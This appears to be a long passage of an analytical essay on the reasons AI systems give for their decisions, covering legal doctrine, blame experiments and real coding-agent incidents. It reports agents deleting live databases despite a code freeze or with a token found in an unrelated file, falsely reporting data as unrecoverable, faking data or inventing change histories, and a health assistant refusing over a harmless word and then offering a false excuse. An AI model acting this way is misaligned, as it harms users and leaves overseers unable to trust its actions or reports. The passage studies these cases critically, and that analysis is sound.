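On either view, an excuse depends on the person's actual state of mind. Suppose a man robs a shop and learns afterwards that a gang had threatened to kill his daughter unless he did. The threat can't excuse him, because it put no pressure on him at the time. An excuse is false if the fact it relies on had no effect on the person.

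The health assistant's excuse about missing records therefore fails on any theory, because the records made no difference to its refusal. Robinson could accept the assistant's justification, that a wrong answer would be dangerous, if refusing was in fact the right thing to do. Fletcher and Gardner could not accept it, because the word "shot", rather than that danger, caused the refusal.

### Where courts accept less

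Some legal doctrines, however, do not depend on the government's actual reasons. When someone challenges an ordinary economic law under the US Constitution, judges apply rational-basis review and uphold the law if they can think of any legitimate reason for it. In 1955 the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting old lenses into new frames without a prescription. The Court listed reasons the legislature might have had, and it didn't matter whether any legislator had voted for the law because of them.

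This leniency toward legislatures has some justification. A legislature has many members who vote for different reasons, so there may be no single reason behind a law, and voters can remove the members. An agency, by contrast, uses power that the legislature delegated to it. Judges are also stricter when a law treats people differently by race or sex. In a 1996 case about a Virginia military college that admitted only men, the Court required a genuine purpose and rejected one that the state had invented for the lawsuit.

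In American job discrimination cases, the employee usually first presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer then gives a lawful reason, and the employee tries to show that this reason is a pretext. Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor at a Missouri halfway house, lost his job, supposedly for breaking rules. The trial judge did not believe the employer, but thought that personal hostility might explain the dismissal just as well as race. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer's reason may find discrimination but does not have to.

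The operative reason still matters under *Hicks*. The Court recognised that disproving one reason doesn't prove another, because an employer who lies may be hiding a grudge or an embarrassing mistake. Discrimination law only forbids employers to act on certain reasons, so Hicks had to prove that his employer had acted on one of them. In the census case, it was enough to show that Ross hadn't given a genuine reason, because the law required him to give the public one.

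### Trusting an algorithm without knowing its reasons

Some philosophers and lawyers think people should stop asking for an algorithm's operative reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one example, John thinks he may have a blood-borne disease, and his motivating reason for donating blood is to get it tested. The normative reasons favour going to his doctor instead, because that would put nobody else at risk.

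They argue that software for explaining complex models can't provide the motivating reasons it is supposed to provide. One popular method, LIME, explains a decision about one person by building a much simpler model that gives the same answer for that person. The simpler model uses a straight line where the real one may follow a curve, so it can match the real model at one point and be wrong elsewhere. Babic and colleagues would rather ask the people responsible for a system to justify how it distributes benefits and harms. If those people can do so and the system is reliable, the public can trust it without knowing how it works.

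Their comparison with paracetamol is good. Doctors have trusted the drug for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. But that trust rests on trials and long use, not on stated reasons. An AI system with a comparable record might deserve similar trust, at least for cases like those in its tests.

The comparison with appeal judges in *Justifiability and AI* is weaker. The paper says that such judges review a trial judge's stated reasons and ignore his actual motives. But appeal judges can do that mostly because they can settle the law themselves. One of the paper's main examples is a system that ranks patients for kidney transplants, which has to weigh medical benefit against fairness. That is much more like an agency's policy choice, for which courts insist on the agency's own grounds. The paper concedes in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter. This concession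 seems larger than the paper allows, since a reviewer who never asks about motives is unlikely to find the bribe.

In another of their examples, an otherwise fair and transparent system for allocating organs cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system can destroy trust in it. Now suppose the system is opaque. It scores one patient at 80 and another at 75 on medical grounds, then cuts the first to 72 because of his car. The second patient gets the kidney. The hospital can truthfully say that she was very ill and likely to do well, and a reviewer who looks only at normative reasons may be satisfied. Someone would discover the fault only by changing the first patient's car and keeping everything else the same.

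Babic and colleagues could reply that they also allow people to examine the overall pattern of outcomes and the process behind it. A pattern might well expose a bias against a large group, but it could easily miss one against the few patients with red sports cars. Nobody can justify a process without knowing which facts change its decisions, and that knowledge is most of what people want from an operative reason. So the claim holds in a narrower form, that people can do without an account of every internal step but need to know what the decision depends on.

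Their argument also does not support justifications that an AI system writes for itself. They want people to give the justifications, doubt that machines should, and admit that justifications can be false.

### When an adequate reason is enough

The cases suggest a rough test for when an adequate reason is enough. It is enough if the decision would still be acceptable had the operative reason been the worst one that the evidence leaves open as a real possibility. Otherwise, people judging the decision should ask for the operative reason and for evidence of it beyond the speaker's word.

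The optician law passes the test because the worst likely explanation is that eye doctors lobbied for it, and courts tolerate lobbying. A mathematical proof written by an AI system also passes, because anyone competent can check the steps and it doesn't matter why the system wrote them. A dismissal fails if race could realistically have been the reason. So does a refused loan, which is partly why credit law makes lenders give their actual reasons. An excuse always fails, because it is a claim about what affected the person giving it.

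## A rejected applicant, a poisonous mushroom and a robot's dilemma

Unlike the judge in the census case, most people who object to a machine's decision can't demand the documents behind it. They have to decide whom to blame from whatever reason the machine gives. Several research teams have recreated this situation with invented stories and rating scales. In most of their experiments, an ordinary reason barely lowered blame of the machine. An objectionable reason had a larger effect, but it increased blame of people rather than of the machine.

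### A rejected applicant

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports the most direct test, three experiments with 1,153 US residents. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, a woman just out of college who applies for a software developer job at a technology firm. The firm, which uses an AI system to decide whom to hire, emails her a rejection a week later. One group read only that. A second group also read that the AI system had rejected her because she lacked the necessary experience, and a third that it had rejected her because she was a woman. Everyone then rated how much blame the AI system, its developer and the firm each deserved, from 0 (none) to 6 (extreme).

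With the reason about experience, average blame of the AI system was 2.68, compared with 3.25 when no reason was given. That gap could easily be due to chance, and blame of the developer and the firm hardly changed. The sexist reason raised blame of the developer from 3.51 to 5.25 and blame of the firm from 3.91 to 5.07. Blame of the AI system, which had supposedly made the decision, was almost unchanged at 3.18.

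Real hiring systems tend to discriminate less directly, and a sensible firm wouldn't give such a reason in an email. The researchers chose this reason to make the discrimination obvious. A bigger weakness is that people rated the rejection as only moderately harmful, so there may have been little blame for a good reason to remove.

### The emergency room

The next experiment, with 406 people, used a case with higher stakes. Taylor goes to a hospital emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, which are common signs of a heart attack. An AI system classes her as non-critical. Depending on the version, it gives no reason, says she has no pre-existing conditions, or says she is a woman. She waits eight hours, and then either a doctor prescribes something for her symptoms or she has a heart attack and dies.

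The last experiment, with 538 people, varied the hospital story. Taylor was either a woman or an African American person, and had symptoms of either a heart attack or kidney failure. Doctors may lawfully take race into account in some decisions about kidney disease, so a real system could give race as its reason. People found the race-based reason about as unfair as the sexist one.

Average blame in the three experiments, on the scale from 0 to 6, was as follows.

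| | No reason | Ordinary reason | Discriminatory reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job application: AI system | 3.25 | 2.68 | 3.18 |
| Job application: developer | 3.51 | 3.78 | 5.25 |
| Job application: firm | 3.91 | 3.90 | 5.07 |
| Heart attack story: AI system | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.71 |
| Heart attack story: developer | 4.27 | 3.96 | 4.96 |
| Heart attack story: hospital | 4.74 | 4.54 | 5.06 |
| Varied hospital story: AI system | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
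| Varied hospital story: developer | 3.88 | 4.02 | 4.88 |
| Varied hospital story: hospital | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.93 |

When Lima and colleagues combined the experiments, they concluded that an ordinary reason had no effect on how much anyone was blamed. For the AI system, "no clear effect" would be a safer conclusion. Weighting the experiments in the table by their precision gives an average drop of 0.23 points in blame of the AI system, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from a drop of 0.53 to a rise of 0.06. A large drop is therefore unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

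The patient's death affected blame more than the ordinary reason did. In the heart attack story, the death raised blame of the hospital from 4.40 to 5.16 and blame of the AI system from 3.15 to 3.75. But it did not noticeably change how people responded to the reasons.

Blame of the AI system depended mostly on whether people thought software could deserve blame. The researchers asked people to explain their ratings and sorted the answers. People who wrote that the machine was to blame, or that it had made the decision, gave it about 1.8 points more blame than others did. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less, and those who pointed to its programming gave it about 1.0 less. A statistical model that included these answers explained 44% of the variation in blame of the AI system, compared with about 3% without them. Some of that difference is to be expected,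 because someone who writes "the system is to blame" is largely repeating her rating in words. Still, it suggests that the system's reasons did so little because people who think blaming software makes no sense have no blame to reduce.

### What an honest reason costs

These results give developers an incentive to keep their systems from admitting discriminatory reasons. Suppose a developer's hiring system rejects women because they are women. Going by the first experiment, the developer can expect a blame score of about 5.3 if the system admits this, 3.5 if it gives no reason and 3.8 if it cites lack of experience. Citing inexperience is no better for the developer than giving no reason, but it lowers blame by about 1.5 points compared with telling the truth. In the two hospital experiments, the developer's blame fell by 1.0 and 0.9 points. Blame for the firm or hospital that used the system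 fell by 1.2 points in the job story, but only by 0.5 and 0.2 in the hospital stories.

So a false reason is worth giving if it draws less blame than the reason it replaces, even if it doesn't lower blame below its starting level. This matters most when customers or regulators insist on an explanation.

Lima and colleagues note that developers could use explanations to hide discrimination. They are somewhat reassured that merely giving an explanation did not shift blame, since developers would then have to mislead people more deliberately. That seems too optimistic. A developer might test several styles of explanation and keep the one that draws the fewest complaints. This would weed out accurate reasons that people dislike, even if no one decided to lie.

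The experiments also leave out the main risk of lying, which is getting caught. Nobody who read that Taylor lacked experience later learned that the system had rejected her for being a woman. When Barry Schlenker's students had reason to doubt a businessperson's story about traffic, they blamed the businessperson much more. People might well blame a developer more if its system was caught giving a false reason than if it had given none.

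### A poisonous mushroom

In at least one study, a different kind of explanation did lower blame of an AI system. Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Reasoning in a Digital Age*, asked 410 people to imagine that they were gathering mushrooms for a meal. The participants looked at 15 photographs and decided which mushrooms to pick, with advice from an AI-based app called Forestly. Half saw only the app's verdict, while the other half also saw which parts of the photograph had most influenced the verdict and some similar pictures from the app's collection.

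Afterwards everyone imagined that they had followed the app's advice and given a friend a mushroom that turned out to be poisonous. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had seen only verdicts rated the AI's blame at 4.15, and people who had also seen the visual explanations rated it at 3.72. The difference was a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread), which psychologists count as small. Both groups blamed themselves more than the AI, at 5.34 and 5.53, and their self-blame did not differ reliably.

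The team then ran a second study with 501 people, in which the task was part of a game. Three groups each saw a different kind of visual explanation, and a fourth saw none. Blame of the AI averaged 4.72 without explanations and 4.53, 4.62 and 4.60 with them. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers say in the body of the paper that they could not replicate their earlier finding. In the abstract, they report that explanations reduced blame in the first study and give other results from the second, but they don't mention the failed replication. Anyone who reads only the abstract will be too confident in the effect.

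The failed replication doesn't show that the original result was a fluke, though. It tested separately two methods that the first study had combined, and its estimates were imprecise. For each of the three kinds of explanation, the 95% confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one in the first study. All three groups also blamed the AI slightly less than the group without explanations did. Together with the results of Lima and colleagues, these findings are consistent with an effect of around a tenth of a standard deviation or with no effect.

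It is unclear why visual explanations would lower blame. Leichtmann and colleagues suggest that people may find it harder to use the AI as a scapegoat once they have seen how it reaches its verdicts, because they could have spotted the error themselves. People who thought they could have spotted the error did blame themselves more. But if people were using the AI as a scapegoat, those who blamed it more should have blamed themselves less, and in the second study the two ratings were unrelated.

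The pictures are also a poor match for the health assistant's reply to the daughter. Forestly showed them before anything went wrong, and they concerned other mushrooms. Nobody complained to the app about the poisoning, and it gave no defence afterwards. The study tests whether people blame a machine less after seeing something of how it works, not whether they accept its explanation.

### A robot's dilemma

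Researchers who study robots have come closer to testing real justifications, because they often use dilemmas in which every choice breaks some rule. In one standard dilemma, an agent can save several people only by sacrificing one. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) put this choice to 316 people in two online experiments. People expected the sacrifice more from robots than from humans, and blamed robots more for not making it. They blamed humans more for making the sacrifice than for doing nothing. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found that people in both Japan and the United States placed greater blame on robots that failed to intervene.

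If people hold robots to different rules, a justification that works for a human may fail for a robot. A man who says he couldn't bring himself to kill an innocent person will probably get some sympathy, but the same words from a robot may only annoy people who expected it to save as many lives as possible.

The best evidence that a machine's reasons can lower blame comes from Malle and Elizabeth Phillips. According to the title of their paper, a robot's justifications mitigate moral criticism and preserve trust, but its explanations do not. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024), which Malle and Phillips co-authored, also says that justifications can mitigate blame when robots break rules. It describes a justification as an appeal to a social or moral rule strong enough to override the one the robot broke, whereas an explanation may only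 say what led to the act. For example, "My sensors gave priority to the nearer person" is an explanation, and "I broke my promise to you because a child was in danger" is a justification.

Rosero and colleagues looked for such overriding rules by asking 498 people about robots that deceive. In one story, a robot cares for Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Maria asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows he died about three years ago but tells her he will be home soon. On a scale from −100 to +100, people gave this lie an average approval of 23. A cleaning robot that secretly films the guests in a rented house scored −75, and a robot that complains of soreness it can't feel, so that a colleague has to take over its work, scored −39.

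The researchers also asked people how they would justify what the robot did. In Maria's story, 58% gave one of the common justifications, such as sparing her pain. Only 24% did so for the secret filming, although some suggested that the robot was guarding against burglars. Like the game warden with the hunter, people who justified the robot's actions supplied an explanation that it had not offered.

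The study measured approval, not blame. As Rosero and colleagues point out, the robots gave no reasons of their own, so the study can't show that people would accept these justifications from a robot. It suggests that people can forgive a machine for a lie that protects somebody, but an unfaithful reason that protects the company is more like the hidden camera.

### When a robot's reasons make no difference

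*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* (Banks and Koban, 2021) found that a robot's stated principles hardly affected how people judged its behaviour. In the study, 410 people watched videos of a human-like robot called Ray. Ray first said that its guiding rule was to help itself, help others, be logical, do good or act normally. It then described seven times it had done something both right and wrong, such as cheating in a trivia contest to catch up with a rival who was also cheating. People rated how good each act was and how responsible Ray was for it.

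Ray's rule made no overall difference to either rating. The biggest gap came in a story in which Ray harms someone to protect its friends. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the act 3.30 if Ray had said it always helps others and 4.30 if it had said it is always logical. Even here, no two of the five groups differed reliably. If the gap is real, perhaps a robot that has just promised to help others looks hypocritical when it hurts someone. A repeat with the robot in the room also found very little, but the pandemic cut that study short at 76 students, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

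But this is weak evidence against justifications. Ray always gave a rule, so the experiment compares the rules only with each other, not with giving no rule. Ray also stated its rule before describing what it had done, and a general promise to be logical does little to answer the specific complaint that Ray cheated. About a third of the people who watched the videos picked a different rule when Banks and Koban asked which one Ray followed.

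A robot's reason can also backfire if it doesn't suit a robot. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (HRI is human-robot interaction), studied a robot's oddly generous offer of a cookie and two dollars. The robot said it had just eaten cookies with friends. People who found a reason like this implausible suspected a catch, trusted the robot less and were less willing to accept. The researchers were not studying blame, but a reason that makes people suspicious is unlikely to reduce it. An AI system's excuse therefore has to sound like something that could be true of a machine, such as "I had no access to his records."

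### Do explanations shield people?

Explanations may also make a machine look more blameworthy, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, a year before the experiments on Taylor. Many supporters of explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons people can understand, hope that explanations will help the public trace a bad decision to the humans responsible. The paper argues that explanations may obscure those humans instead.

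The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons the person acted on. A system that states reasons seems to have acted on reasons, and therefore intentionally, and people blame intentional agents more. Explanations also make a system look more capable of preventing harm, which raises blame in the path model. Developers could exploit both effects by drawing attention to the machine's part in a decision and away from their own. They could even shift responsibility to the person the decision harmed, for instance by telling a rejected applicant what she should have done differently, as if the outcome had been under her control.

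The later experiments count against this argument, though it is plausible. Ordinary explanations did not raise blame of the AI system, and if anything lowered it. The discriminatory reason is an even better test, because if people treated the machine as an agent acting on reasons, a sexist reason should have made them blame it more, and it didn't. They seem to have taken the machine's bad reason as evidence about its developer.

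Blaming a machine doesn't seem to spare its developer either. In Lima and colleagues' experiments, people who wrote that the machine was to blame also blamed its developer slightly more. In the second mushroom study, people who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more (a fairly strong correlation of 0.63). People can blame one party more without blaming another less, at least when a survey lets them give high ratings to everyone.

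According to Lima and colleagues, an experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake. That may have been fair if the explanation showed that the users were not at fault.

People can also avoid blame by using a machine that explains nothing. Rosero and colleagues describe research by Gratch and Fast in which students got harsh feedback while preparing for an exam. The students blamed a pre-programmed AI assistant less than an on-screen figure they thought a human was controlling live. *Hiding Behind Machines* examines the same concern, using punishment as a proxy for blame. According to its subtitle, artificial agents may help people evade punishment.

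How much the machine decides for itself probably matters more here than whether it explains itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people about a user whose AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, people gave the user 87 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money, and the AI had chosen to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74. This drop doesn't mean the AI did much to protect the user from blame, because someone who asks for money has done less wrong than someone who orders a theft. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, people judged the human to be the greater cause, so following an AI's instructions apparently does little to excuse a person.

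The AI systems in these stories don't defend themselves, but the results suggest that an AI's stated reason could still reduce the blame placed on the user. A system that says "I decided that this was the fastest way" claims to have chosen the method itself, and people may then blame the user less. If the user had ordered that method, the statement would be false and the user would escape blame unfairly. None of these experiments tests that possibility.

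### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as a reason. A justification can lower blame only if people think the machine broke a rule and the reason answers their complaint. When Taylor doesn't get the job, it isn't obvious that anyone has done wrong. Lack of experience is a good reason to reject an applicant, but readers of the version without a reason could easily have assumed it. In the hospital story, something has clearly gone wrong, but the absence of pre-existing conditions doesn't explain why the system ignored signs of a heart attack. Neither story tests the strong kind of justification that Malle and Phillips found to lower blame.

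Excuses have been tested even less. The machines in the stories about Taylor, Forestly and Ray never say that they lacked information or could not have prevented the harm. Yet excuses helped more than justifications in the meta-analysis of explanations between people. They also suit errors better. Nobody could justify calling a poisonous mushroom edible, but the app could say that the photograph was blurred. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distinction to repairing trust in humans and robots. A study of blame could do the same by offering excuses for errors and justifications for choices.

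A study's results also depend on whose blame it measures. Lima and colleagues found that even a sexist reason made almost no difference to how much people blamed the AI system, but its effect on blame for the developer was the largest in any of their experiments.

Severity explains the differences less convincingly. Scott and Lyman would expect an account that works for a dead turtle to fail for a dead child. Reasons should therefore have helped less when Taylor died, but Lima and colleagues found no such pattern in the heart attack story. Even in the milder ending, though, a sick woman waited eight hours for a doctor. A reason might still help with a trivial complaint, as an empty reason seemed to do at the copying machine.

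Many of the studies were also too small to detect a small effect reliably. An experiment needs about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, and almost 1,600 in each group for a difference of a tenth. In the experiments of Lima and colleagues, the groups that heard an ordinary reason or none had between 68 and 196 people. If the true effect were small, we would expect groups of that size to produce a mixture of small drops in blame and apparent failures to lower it.

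### The missing comparison

None of these studies varied whether a machine's reason was faithful and measured the effect on blame. Participants read a reason and responded to it, and, as in the experiment with the late student, nobody told them the truth afterwards.

The experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Two groups could read about the health assistant and its excuse about missing records. One group would learn that engineers had found that the missing records did cause the refusal, and the other that the word "shot" had caused it. A third group would hear no reason for the refusal. If the first two groups blamed the assistant equally, and less than the third did, the faithfulness of the excuse would not have affected how much they blamed it.

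If the readers who learned about "shot" instead blamed the assistant more, they might be objecting to the false excuse, or they might think that refusing because of a harmless word is worse than refusing for lack of records. To separate these explanations, the experiment needs another group who read that the assistant openly said it refused because of the word "shot". The two groups would then differ only in whether the assistant gave its real reason. Readers should also rate the assistant and its developer separately, since people who disregard a machine's sexism when deciding how much to blame it may also disregard its false excuses, and hold both against the company that built it.

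## Coding agents that deleted databases and explained why

Most of the machines in the blame experiments, and the harm they did, were fictional. Coding agents have since done real damage and explained it to the people affected. A coding agent is a language model that writes code and runs commands on a computer, often without anyone approving each step. In two well-known incidents, an agent deleted a company's live database and, when its user asked why, mostly blamed itself.

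### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes software from requests in plain English. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) describes how he first called Replit addictive, then complained that it hid bugs behind fake data and false reports. The agent then deleted his production database, which held live data, even though he had declared a code freeze meant to prevent any changes. According to Fortune, the database covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

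When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. "This was a catastrophic failure on my part," it wrote. Lemkin asked it to rate the severity of its actions, and it answered 95 out of 100, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

The agent also told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. Replit has a rollback feature that returns a project to an earlier state, but the agent said it had destroyed every version and that a rollback couldn't restore databases. Lemkin believed this at first, but then the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback reversed database changes too. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated summary, still refers to "permanent data loss" despite the recovery.

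Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit had been using a single database for previews, testing and live data. The company began separating them, promised a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code, and said it would compensate Lemkin. Masad also said the agent had lacked the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That could explain why it was wrong about the rollback.

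### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. Crane says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

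The agent needed an access token to do that, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command, in nine seconds. The volume turned out to hold the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups. The latest backup Crane could recover was three months old, and the next morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

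Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The reply began with "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", apparently a line from its instructions, and continued, "and that's exactly what I did." The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked or read Railway's documentation. It quoted a rule against destructive commands, admitted that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given".

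Railway later recovered all the data. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. He disputes Crane's complaint that every Railway token gave full access. He says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, and the company extended this to commands sent by programs.

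### Mostly confessions

A confession admits both that the act was wrong and that the speaker is responsible, so it is neither an excuse nor a justification. The two agents confessed but also said things that could partly excuse them. In a later incident, an agent gave an explanation closer to a pure excuse. After wiping a developer's home directory during a backup, it replied "Sorry, typo", according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*.

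| Statement | Kind | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: it "panicked instead of thinking" | Excuse (will not free) | Logs could show whether the queries came back empty, but not panic |
| Replit: it violated Lemkin's instructions | Confession | The conversation and the command log |
| Replit: the data cannot be restored | Neither; a false report | Trying the rollback |
| PocketOS: it guessed that only staging would be affected | Excuse (mistaken belief) within a confession | Anything the agent wrote before the deletion |
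| PocketOS: it wanted to "fix" the credentials | A possible justification, which the agent rejected | The commands leading up to the deletion |
| PocketOS: it never checked or read the documentation | Confession | The record of files and pages it opened |
| Later incident: "Sorry, typo" | Excuse (accident) | The command itself |

Under the path model of blame, the PocketOS confession is very damaging. The agent wrote that it should have asked first or found a safer solution, which concedes that it had both the duty and the ability to prevent the harm. An agent that acted on a mistaken belief might escape some blame if it could not have known better.

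### Asking a model why

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. When Crane asked his question, the model wrote a reply that fitted the earlier conversation, which included its rules and the commands it had run. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that such a reply comes from a separate computation, which is not guaranteed to use whatever drove the original decision. The model may instead infer a plausible explanation from what it did.

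*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment that separates these possibilities. The researchers randomly determined which option a model picked and added that choice to the conversation. The model's later explanations supported whichever option was selected. When the researchers instead added a choice along with a reason for it, the model repeated that reason. So a model can report a reason that is already in the conversation, but it will also produce one for a choice that was made without a reason.

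People also give mistaken reasons for their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose between identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as the reason. In later experiments on choice blindness, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice the swap and went on to explain why they had preferred the face they had just rejected. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) says that patients who confabulate after brain injuries aren't lying, because they believe their explanations, and the same is true of these participants. An agent that claims to have panicked may be doing something similar, though it is harder to say whether an agent believes anything.

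The wording of the question also affects the answer. In *Do not yell at the language model*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suspects that Lemkin kept pressing the agent about its mistakes until it admitted to making everything up. He notes that Lemkin also had the agent write an apology letter to Replit's support team. Goedecke argues that a model continues the conversation it is in, so an accusation tends to make it reply as if it were guilty, and that reply then influences the next one.

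*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) includes a real exchange in which a furious developer told an agent that its changes would have deleted a store of user accounts "AGAIN". The agent answered that it had just tried to make a change that "would have deleted it AGAIN". The agent may have been right, but it had copied the developer's accusation, including the capitals.

Models can also confess to things they have no particular tendency to do. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models about traits such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama 3.3 admitted to traits it had not been trained to have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. The researchers call these false confessions, though some may be accurate, since language models do invent citations without special training. Because the rates differ so much, the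 same admission can be much stronger evidence from one model than from another.

Explaining a mistake fluently isn't a sign of good judgment. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess which answer a teenager had written, told them which one it was, and asked them to explain their reasoning. In 603 sessions, the models blamed something external only four times. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

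An investigator with a saved copy of the conversation could test whether the agent's explanation depends on how she asks for it. She could restore the agent to the moment after the deletion and ask "Why did you ignore my rules?", then restore it again and ask "What did you know about that volume?" If the stated cause changes with the question, it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

### What can still be trusted

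An agent's statement can still be useful. Much of the PocketOS confession describes what the agent did, which Crane could check against the record of its commands. The truth of "You never asked me to delete anything," for example, doesn't depend on what went on inside the model. But claims that an agent guessed or panicked describe an inner cause, which an ordinary log doesn't contain.

Even a true report can leave out a lot. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 real coding sessions and found that an agent's report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions. Some reports are also false. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes an agent that caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that shifted the blame. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) discusses the work of Hasan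 and Biswas, who recommend tying an agent's reports to its command history and to checks on the state of the system.

There is also some evidence that models can have some limited access to their own workings, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews it and calls the results mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and the results suggested that it used information an outside observer would lack. But when Song and colleagues asked models about grammar, each model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

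*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports more surprising evidence for introspection. Researchers trained a model on fixed descriptions of its behaviour. Its behaviour drifted during training, and its self-descriptions came to fit the new behaviour better than the descriptions it had learned from. This is hard to explain if the model was only repeating what it was taught. Still, the evidence comes mostly from specially trained models describing their general tendencies, which is very different from an ordinary coding agent explaining one disastrous command.

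### Where the blame went

People seldom blamed the agent alone in these incidents. But nobody measured how much they blamed it before and after reading its statements, so the incidents can't show whether the statements lowered blame.

Lemkin was angry at Replit's product, and Masad accepted that the company should have made the deletion impossible. Others thought users should take more care. A Forrester analyst told TechTarget that software developers should never rely on AI guardrails alone.

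In the PocketOS case, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and said he would leave the question of the model maker's responsibility to a later post. He used the confession as evidence against Cursor, which had advertised safeguards against destructive commands. Many readers blamed Crane instead. The Daily WTF criticized him for storing the token in his code, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the decision to give an agent access to live systems. In a FreeBSD forum thread that borrowed Crane's title, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one user asked who gives an agent enough control to delete everything. Another compared the title to saying "my tarot deck confessed to me" and objected that the agent hadn't confessed at all.

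The people involved offered excuses more readily than the agent did. Crane wrote that he didn't know the token could delete volumes. Railway said the right kind of token existed but was hard to pick out. Both excuses are appeals to defeasibility and are probably true.

In a third incident, people again blamed the user even though the agent frankly admitted its mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleted about 48,000 of a developer's working files because it followed 614 folders that were really pointers to files elsewhere. It told him, "I broke something". According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), Reddit users enjoyed the message and then faulted the developer for neglecting basic precautions. Similarly, in every scenario in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some interviewees blamed the person using the AI and others blamed its programmer.

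### Did the confessions hide the real problem?

A detailed confession could be convenient for everyone except the agent, because it makes a problem with permissions and backups look like the fault of a reckless machine. This view has some support, since Crane put the confession in his title and Fortune put the Replit agent's apology in its headline. The PocketOS confession also omits the token and the backups.

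But any distraction was brief among people who build software. Crane's post spends far more space on Railway's design than on the confession. His critics immediately focused on the token. Replit and Railway both changed their systems within days. General readers who saw only the headlines may have formed a different impression.

The confessions may still have misled people about the cause. Both agents emphasised the rules they had broken, which makes it seem that firmer rules would help. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tested this sort of explanation by rebuilding reported incidents offline. For the Replit incident, they asked current models to fix a bug during a code freeze. The project's tests ran on the live database in one version and on a temporary database in the other.

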